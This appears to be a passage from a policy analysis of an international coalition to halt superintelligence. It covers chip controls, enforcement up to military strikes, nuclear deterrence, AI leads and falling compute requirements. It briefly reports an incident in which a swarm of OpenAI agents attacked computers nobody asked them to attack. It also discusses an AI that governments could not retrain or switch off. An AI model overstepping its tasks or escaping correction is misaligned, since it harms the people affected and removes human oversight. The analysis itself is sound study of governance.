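Members would first restrict hardware sales to non-members. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need the technical body's permission to sell any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. The permission rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so it would affect much more than an outsider's AI industry. The plan depends on the same few suppliers as current chip controls.

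The rules on AI services are looser. No article stops outsiders from renting chips inside the coalition or using members' models over the internet, though the notes suggest that members could ban both. Members are also free to import AI services. An outsider with a better model than members are allowed to build could therefore sell access to companies in member countries, and the members' restraint would make defying them more profitable. Members could close this gap with trade restrictions, but they would have to give up a product that their own firms could not legally match.

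In return for joining, members could buy AI chips and keep using them as long as inspectors could verify that the use was permitted. Both Council members would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking equipment, because a state might join, build a chip factory and leave. Access to chips would benefit a country that has few, but one that already owns large data centres would mainly be keeping what it had, under supervision.

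If an outsider carried on, members would impose trade and financial sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and appeal to the UN Security Council. The last resort is what the agreement calls "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Members could skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

Any use of force must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain which activities it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not seize territory or try to change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate.

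Two features make force easier to use than those conditions suggest. Any member may act on "credible evidence" without prior approval, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The agreement also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An outsider that trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would fall under this presumption, although such models can already be downloaded. A member could use the presumption against a rival it wanted to attack anyway. The Council could find the attack improper, but the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself.

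### Why leaving does not end the obligation

A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year it must move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After that it faces the same threat of force as any other outsider. Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains the same rule.

Scher and colleagues would keep a state bound by the agreement after it withdraws, because North Korea left the NPT and then tested a bomb. If leaving ended the obligation, a state could join to get chips and withdraw once it had enough. They think the danger comes from the activity itself, so it makes no difference to them whether the state doing it ever signed.

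The rule is hardest to apply to the United States and China, the two states that matter most. If the United States withdrew, China would have to supervise the removal of American data centres through a council on which the United States might still have a veto. Scher and colleagues admit that deterring withdrawal is difficult and suggest stronger measures that their draft leaves out. Each side could install switches that can permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could be designed to stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.

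Destroying the chips would be safer still. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state starting without chips or a supply chain might take a decade or more to build what it needed, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against destroying the chips because they expect monitoring to work and want to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

### A coalition without the superpowers

Researchers at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed that middle powers restrain the superpowers. Middle powers here are countries with considerable economic weight but little chance of winning a race to superintelligence. They would therefore give up less through restraint than the United States or China would, and they would still share in a catastrophe if the race caused one.

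Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, objects that the plan requires these countries to threaten an ally they depend on. Most of the richer ones rely on American military protection, and several also rely on American cloud services and AI models. The 2025 shipping vote supports his objection, since some governments gave in to American threats when much less than their defence was at stake.

The middle powers would also have to recruit nearly every other country before their tariffs seriously threatened both superpowers at once. The United States and China together produce more than 40 per cent of world GDP, so a coalition of all other countries would have less than 60 per cent. In Hagen and Schneider's simulations, a climate club facing retaliation needed well over half of world GDP before it would grow.

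Middle powers' best leverage is over chips, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control inputs that American firms cannot replace. The United States therefore depends on them, as they do on it. But these four would bear nearly all of the retaliation, and two of them rely on American help against a hostile neighbour. Middle powers might do better to use the same leverage to press for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which would be less risky for them.

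### Whether Washington and Beijing would join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A coalition of this kind therefore needs both countries to start, and an agreement between them would give them time to deal with outsiders.

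Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that in September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

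The planned US-China AI incident channel needs rules that do not yet exist. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to share testing methods as well as alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

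Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

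Trump also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead and that Washington is tightening its limits on China's access to chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

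Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages. The two governments would start with a joint declaration against certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, make yearly confidential disclosures about their most consequential systems, and give advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps. By late 2026, the governments had an unwritten understanding about military decisions and a plan for a communication channel. Neither had offered to limit its own training, and the chip dispute had worsened.

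MIRI answers doubts about the two governments by arguing that enemies have joined forces before against a worse threat. *The Coalition* (2025) lists examples from the Greek cities that fought Persia to the Allies of the Second World War. In China, the Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is a less obvious enemy than an invading army, but expects the threat to become clearer.

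The examples show that rivals can cooperate, but they are less encouraging about how long cooperation lasts. Spain, Venice and the Pope formed the Holy League against the Ottoman Empire in 1571, but Venice made a separate peace in 1573. Chinese Nationalist troops attacked an allied Communist army in 1941, while Japan still occupied much of the country. A halt on superintelligence might have to last for decades. Its members would also be the states best placed to build superintelligence, so a state that left, unlike Venice, could create the very danger the coalition had formed to prevent.

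### Outsiders with nuclear weapons

Seven states besides the United States and China have or are believed to have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Any of them could threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack on its data centres, and no coalition would want to test that threat.

Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, and that members must treat it accordingly. A leader who believed this might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop one from being built. But the threat is credible only if the target thinks the leader believes this, and the more confident a government is that its own project is safe, the more likely it is to suspect a bluff.

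A coalition led by the United States and China could also slow the seven states by withholding supplies, since none of them can make advanced AI chips in quantity without foreign equipment. Scher and colleagues expect some of these states to want seats on the Executive Council, and say that the permanent members of the Security Council will join only if it suits their interests. The coalition could probably win their consent more easily with incentives than with coercion. North Korea is the hardest case because decades of sanctions have not made it disarm, but it is also a long way from building superintelligence.

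If either of the two leading members, the United States and China, defected, the coalition would face a nuclear superpower with much of the world's computing power. The coalition could not safely bomb it, and sanctions would be expensive for everyone. The agreement therefore depends on both countries continuing to want it.

### States that never signed

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that is not a party to it without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any such obligation expressly in writing.

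A coalition could carry out much of the MIRI plan without an outsider's consent. Any government may refuse to sell chips, and may impose most sanctions, unless it has promised otherwise in a trade agreement. But the agreement's first article reserves to members the right to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that has not signed is not legally bound by this article and may lawfully keep using its data centres.

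Scher and colleagues base the use of force against an outsider on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, not on the outsider's consent. They argue that superintelligence would threaten every state wherever someone built it. Most lawyers would reject a claim of self-defence against a capability that does not yet exist, for the same reasons that apply to preventive strikes on reactors. The agreement could still stop members from punishing one another for an attack. A state that had joined and then left would have a weaker complaint than one that never signed, because it had accepted the terms for withdrawal. Even so, a treaty clause probably could not make an otherwise unlawful attack on that state legal.

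The UN Security Council offers a better legal route because it can impose duties on every UN member, as it did with nuclear export controls in 2004. A coalition led by the United States and China would hold two of the five vetoes. It would still need Russia, Britain and France not to use theirs, which is another reason to bring them in early.

Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues cite the NPT as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. It could accept a similar arrangement for AI if its government consented.

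### When restraint is in a state's own interest

All these means of enforcement matter less if governments do not want superintelligence built, even by themselves, as Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour an American race to build it usually assume, then a rival has reason to attack before losing the race, and developers under pressure to win are more likely to lose control of what they build. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too.

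A government's incentive to build superintelligence can depend on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 100 by controlling superintelligence, lose 60 if a rival controlled it, and lose 1,000 if nobody could control it. Suppose also that the chance of losing control is the same whoever builds it, and that if both governments race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the government's expected gain or loss if it puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent or at 5 per cent.

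| What happens | 10% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only this government races | −10 | 45 |
| Both race | −82 | −31 |
| Only the rival races | −154 | −107 |

At 5 per cent, the government does better by racing regardless of what its rival does, which makes the situation a prisoners' dilemma. At 10 per cent, it prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, because even winning the race carries too much risk. The preference changes at about 9 per cent, and above that level a government will keep its promise without the threat of a penalty if it has good evidence that its rival is doing the same.

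The belief also affects how a government treats outsiders. At either level, the government would think it worth stopping a rival's project. At 10 per cent it would then hold back too, so its enforcement would serve the coalition, but at 5 per cent it would go ahead with its own project, as the members of a denial coalition do.

But in both columns, a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Two governments that both fear superintelligence could therefore still build it if neither could check what the other was doing, which is why Scher and colleagues devote so much of their text to inspections.

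Leaders would therefore have to believe that the danger is large and that their own project poses it as much as anyone else's, and they would have to be able to see that the other side agrees. Expert opinion does not settle how large the danger is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The probability at which leaders would hold back also depends on how they value that outcome. If they counted it as a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, a 1 per cent chance would be enough.

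American leaders do not yet talk as if they believed the second point, and they reason as a government below the threshold would. According to Frudd, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against them, and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins".

MIRI hopes that leaders will change their minds as the danger becomes more obvious. The most persuasive evidence might come from systems close to those the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers train such systems before an agreement takes effect, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones.

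## Whether a lead in AI would let a small coalition police the world

A small coalition with a large enough lead in AI might not need to recruit dozens of other states to make its penalties hurt. It could use its better systems to find and disable hidden projects and to outmatch any army that resisted. But the present lead is a matter of months, and it would shrink while the coalition restrained its own development.

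### The case for a dominant coalition

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described such a plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an entente, would secure its own chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The entente would raise both L and s in the compliance inequality.

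Such a coalition would hold what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence* (2014) defined this as a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave a reason someone might want that much control. If a future technology let a small group destroy civilisation, governments would need preventive policing, meaning the ability to watch people closely enough to stop almost anyone from using it. Some body would also need the power to make every state do this. Bostrom calculated that if monitoring one person cost $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He presented these measures as what safety might require in such a world, and warned that the same powers could entrench a tyranny.

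Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, wants to use the lead for a different purpose. He argues that developers must slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access that an employee has. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
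2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The size of the lead limits the second step, because Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if the democracies slow down by more than their lead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his measures for preserving it, including tighter chip controls and a crackdown on smuggling. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable and proposed legal speed limits on AI that builds better AI.

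The intended purpose of a lead in AI changed from military superiority in 2024 to time for safety work in 2026, and a coalition cannot use the same months of its lead for both.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general capability. On that index, American companies have built every leading model since 2023. The index also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Any outsider with enough chips to run them can therefore have at least the capability of the best open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately compared the cyber skills of open-weight and frontier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later comparison.

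| What the researchers compared | Lag behind the leading models |
|---|---|
| Chinese models, general capability, 2023–25 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, general capability, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models, cyber skills, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

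AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. It may since have widened again. In April 2026 two American models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI has seen, and AISI does not claim that open-weight models will soon repeat them.

These measures probably understate the lead, because they count from the day a company releases a model, and American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months for this, which would put China roughly nine months behind.

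### Turning better models into power

Amodei expects advanced AI to be like a country of ten million Nobel Prize winners in a data centre. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he suggested such AI would speed up a country's economy and science, and could also control drone swarms and analyse intelligence.

Better models increase cyber power more directly than other kinds of power, because a cyberattack needs little besides software. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model AISI tested got as far as a leading American model released less than seven months earlier. This suggests that an advantage in cyberattack would last about as long as the lead in models. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the test does not show that either model could break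 into a well-guarded military system.

An AI lead of a few months is short compared with the years that armed forces usually take to buy new equipment and learn to use it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a country with weaker AI could still win if it had already built that AI into drones, robots and missile targeting while its rival's better AI was only answering questions in data centres. China's manufacturing strength makes this a practical worry.

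Policing may need less power than domination, though. AI that could sort through satellite images, shipping records and intercepted messages might find hidden chip clusters that human analysts miss, which would raise p, the chance of catching a violation. A coalition could do that with a modest lead, without a decisive advantage. It would still need to collect the images and intercepts, and a better model would not make up for missing data on a building that no sensor reaches.

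The small lead could also become a large one if AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that only a very rapid leap could give one state a decisive military advantage, since rivals can keep up with gradual progress, and that the risk of losing control of the AI is highest during such a leap. A restraint coalition could therefore gain decisive superiority only by making the kind of leap it was formed to prevent, and which Amodei now wants speed limits to stop.

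### Outsiders that can retaliate

A coalition would have a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state only if it could defeat that state's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. It would have to find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, disable the systems used to order a launch, or shoot down the weapons launched in retaliation.

An attacker would have to be extremely reliable at stopping warheads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average, two would get through, and the chance of at least one getting through would be 87 per cent. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each warhead.

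Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite three recent analyses for the view that a lead in AI would let a small coalition police the world only under a demanding set of technical conditions. In one, Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not give a state a decisive advantage. In another, the 2025 article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that even a large lead in AI would make a leader confident enough to attack. Better analysis of sensor data would help the attacker, but the defender can add decoys, move its launchers more often or build more warheads. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real target.

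These analyses cover technologies that people can foresee, and a superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of. The independence assumption in the example could also fail in the attacker's favour, since a single cyberattack on the command system might stop every launch at once. But a leader who relied on such a method would risk losing several cities if it failed the first time. The threatened state could also prepare to launch on the first warning of an attack, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely even if the coalition never intended to strike.

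Like preventive strikes, a lead in AI would be more useful against an outsider that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, but such a state is also easier to stop by other means.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bostrom uses this period as a loose analogy for a lead in AI. The American government offered to give up its monopoly in return for international control of atomic weapons, and some people urged it to threaten war instead.

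Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining onwards, and help countries use atomic energy peacefully. Violators would face punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the control system was working.

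The Baruch Plan asked the weaker side to stop work on the bomb and open its territory to inspection while the stronger side kept its weapons for an unspecified time. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and it refused to surrender its veto or accept such intrusive inspection. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan still needed the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Stalin had made his own bomb project a crash program two weeks after Hiroshima. The United States had raised b, the value of getting the bomb, by showing what the weapon could do.

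Others favoured force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

The United States had too little usable power to make that threat work. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. Its atomic monopoly did not even stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by themselves force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. America's allies there would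 have suffered the consequences of the attack. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

American officials also misjudged how long they had. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953, four years later than it did, partly because the agency did not know how much Soviet spies had learned.

An AI coalition would start from a weaker position in most respects than the United States did with the atomic bomb. The American monopoly was total and lasted four years, and the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The present lead in AI is partial and only a matter of months, and the main rival has a nuclear arsenal. The coalition would have one advantage, because advanced AI might help its owner design weapons, run factories and collect intelligence, whereas atomic bombs could not help anyone build bombers.

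### Restraint uses up the lead

The lead is easiest to measure in months of progress at normal speed. Suppose a coalition has a four-month lead and has slowed outsiders to half speed. If the coalition stops its own development, outsiders close half a month of the gap every month and catch up after 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 months. More generally, the time until outsiders catch up is the lead divided by the difference between their speed and the coalition's.

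| Lead | Outsiders' speed | Coalition's speed | Time until outsiders catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Full | Stopped | 4 months |
| 4 months | Half | Stopped | 8 months |
| 4 months | Half | Quarter | 16 months |
| 7 months | Half | Stopped | 14 months |
| 4 months | Half | Half | Never |

A coalition that relies on its lead to police outsiders can't use up the whole lead on a pause. If outsiders move at half speed, a four-month lead allows an eight-month pause. But if the coalition must stay three months ahead to enforce anything, it can use up only one month of that lead, and the pause shrinks to two months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. With outsiders at half speed, a full pause of that length would require a lead of six to twelve months, with nothing kept in reserve for enforcement.

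Half speed is an assumption that the record of chip controls does not establish. ChinaTalk gives a different reason to expect outsiders to slow down, which is that they learn from the leader. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, and later buy the same training materials at a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should put them 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of that gap. If the leader slowed down, its followers would have less to copy.

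This makes a moderate slowdown safer for the leader than it first appears, and ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. It helps less with a complete halt, because the Chinese companies would still have their own researchers and chips, and any progress they made would narrow the gap with a coalition that had stopped.

A coalition may also never decide that its lead is large enough for it to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have stayed months behind, yet American commentators keep pointing to China's electricity, engineers or data as signs that it is about to catch up. Qian thinks most of these advantages matter little to the most advanced models over the length of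 a slowdown. If she is right, a bigger lead would not end the worry, which depends little on the size of the lead.

### Keeping the best AI for the enforcers

A coalition could keep its lead by restricting what its companies sell while an enforcement agency kept building better systems. Outsiders cannot copy a model without being able to use it, and ChinaTalk expects that even delaying public releases would roughly preserve the American lead and might widen it.

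But the coalition would then be a denial coalition, forbidding others to build what its own agency was building. If developing the technology is itself dangerous, the agency's work would expose everyone to that danger. The agency could reduce the risk by freezing its system once it was good enough for monitoring, but outsiders would then gradually catch up.

Outsiders could not easily tell a system for enforcement from one for conquest. The Chinese government's supporters already see Amodei's plan as a system for conquest. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the plan as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. An outsider that fears domination values its own programme more highly, so b rises.

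Trust inside the coalition would suffer too. British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. An AI entente would face the same problem, because American companies build all the leading models. The Netherlands, Japan and other members would supply essential equipment but depend on the United States for the AI system that enforced the rules.

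### Rivals who act first

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage already deters states from seeking a decisive advantage through AI. If one state came close to dominance, they argue, its rivals would attack its AI projects before they lost the race, starting with spying and cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. The three writers call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

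Katzke and Futerman think the leader can escape a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what the technology can do, if it keeps the project secret, or if the rivals still think they can win. None of these conditions suits a coalition trying to police the world. It would have to announce its rules, its data centres would be visible from space, and a rival that thought it could win would have little reason to obey.

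If the leader is four months ahead, sabotage only has to delay its programme by four months to bring the two sides level. Theft would do the same at less risk, as Soviet spies showed in the 1940s.

Patell and Guest note that estimates of the danger of preventive war vary widely, with those of Hendrycks and his co-authors among the highest. A rival would have to notice in time, know which sites to attack, and risk war with a nuclear power over an advantage that may never exist. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States while only the United States had nuclear weapons. Fear of sabotage could also lead each side to hold back, but it would not help a coalition that wants to enforce limits on others while exempting itself.

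### Promises not to abuse the advantage

Outsiders and weaker members would want to know what the enforcer would do with its power once nobody could resist. Amodei acknowledges that democracies could be dangerous too. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he asked for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone". Katzke and Futerman expect a successful American superintelligence project to undermine American democracy, because whoever controlled it could overpower opponents at home as well as abroad.

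Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. First, the promise must hold after power has shifted. A penalty that restrains a government today, such as a damaged reputation or the loss of a large sum of money, may mean little to a government that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Second, leaders and their aims can change. An aggressive government could also make the same promises as a restrained one and wait until it had the power to break them.

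They distinguish signals that make breaking a promise damaging to whoever made it from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make the abuse difficult or impossible. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, using hardware to limit what an AI can do, and changing who may authorise its use in war. They consider other options, such as systems that degrade automatically, much more speculative.

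Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent war if a rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would get it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 30 per cent chance that it would use it to destroy the rival's independence. The overall risk is 9 per cent. If the rival would go to war over any risk above 5 per cent, measures that halve the chance of such use would prevent war by cutting the overall risk to 4.5 per cent. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the same measures would only cut the risk from 30 per cent to 15, still above the threshold. Reassurance therefore works best while the advantage is in doubt, and a coalition that needs outsiders to believe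 in its superiority makes its own assurances less effective.

Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea trade chips, equipment and diplomatic support for guaranteed access to American AI, and be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses. It says they could also demand kill switches on American data centres that would let them destroy the hardware if the United States cut them off. It adds that they should, as a last resort, insist that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to crush them.

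The kill switches would give weaker members leverage over the enforcer that does not depend on its goodwill, but a hostile state that stole or seized the controls could disable the coalition's AI. The refusal is harder to secure. Forethought explains that it would bind the United States only if no American government could retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one, which would mean permanently giving an AI political and military power. Inspectors would have to establish whether the AI would win a struggle against people trying to overrule it, which they could not learn by checking how a company trained the model. Middle powers would also have to ask early, because their chips and support are worth less to the United States the further ahead it gets.

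## Whether a coalition could hold once advanced AI is widespread

Training the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so a coalition has relatively few developers to watch. But the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, as developers find better algorithms and training data.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a hundredfold fall takes ln 100 ÷ ln g years. Estimates of g vary widely, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows. In 2024 Anson Ho and co-authors estimated it at 3, using models from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, and their main method gives 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might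 Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute. The median line gives 16, and a weighted average gives 60.

| Estimate | g | Range | Years for a hundredfold fall | Years across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 4.2 | 1.1–11.4 |
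| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2–50 | 2.6 | 1.2–6.6 |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's article | 10 | 2–50 | 2.0 | 1.2–6.6 |
| MIRI, median for 2023–25 | 16 | Not given | 1.7 | Not given |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20 | 2–200 | 1.5 | 0.9–6.6 |

The first two ranges are 95 per cent intervals and the others are 80 per cent intervals. The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and because capability tests soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. Some models also do better on tests than in real work, which would make progress look faster than it is.

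A halt on large training runs might slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6 times as efficient when training used 10^15 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Much of the past progress in algorithms may therefore come from a few old ideas that yield larger gains as developers use more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the past improvement would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

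But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so that conclusion depends on a very long extrapolation. Better data can also raise efficiency without larger training runs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, whose developers used distillation to keep 97 per cent of a larger model's capability with about 3 per cent of its training compute. If a coalition let people keep using existing models, they could train smaller ones this way.

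### How many actors a coalition would have to watch

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes up to 100,000 chips. If a dangerous model needs that many, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then at g = 3 it reaches 1,000 chips in 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably find a cluster that small. The requirement reaches 16 chips, the most their agreement would let anyone own without monitoring, in 8.0 years at g = 3, 4.9 years at g = 6 and 3.2 years at g = 16.

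As hardware gets cheaper, more actors can afford to train advanced AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If the computing needed to train a given model also falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), the cost of training it falls a hundredfold in 3.4 years. The number of chips a coalition would have to track is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s.

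The coalition is more likely to miss a violator when more organisations own enough chips to break its limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five organisations own at least 100,000 chips, 500 own at least 1,000, and one in fifty would defy the limits. If the number of chips needed to break the limits falls from 100,000 to 1,000, the expected number of violators rises from 0.1 to 10. If the coalition has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each of ten violators, its chance of stopping them all is 60 per cent. One missed violator may be enough to make the coalition fail when safety depends on the least restrained actor.

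People who download a finished model do not need to train one. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that a few chips can run a frontier model. If a released model is dangerous, the coalition has to control everyone who could run it.

### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, asks what would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. He assumes a regime like the one Scher and colleagues propose, and rates 15 developments by how hard they would be to reverse.

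| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the limits |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
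| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a much more efficient method appears; someone builds a dangerous model; someone releases one; a model that can spread without human help gets out |

Most of the political obstacles could disappear if leaders changed their minds, but most of the technical obstacles would remain. If governments wait until everyone agrees on the danger, it may be too late for agreement to help.

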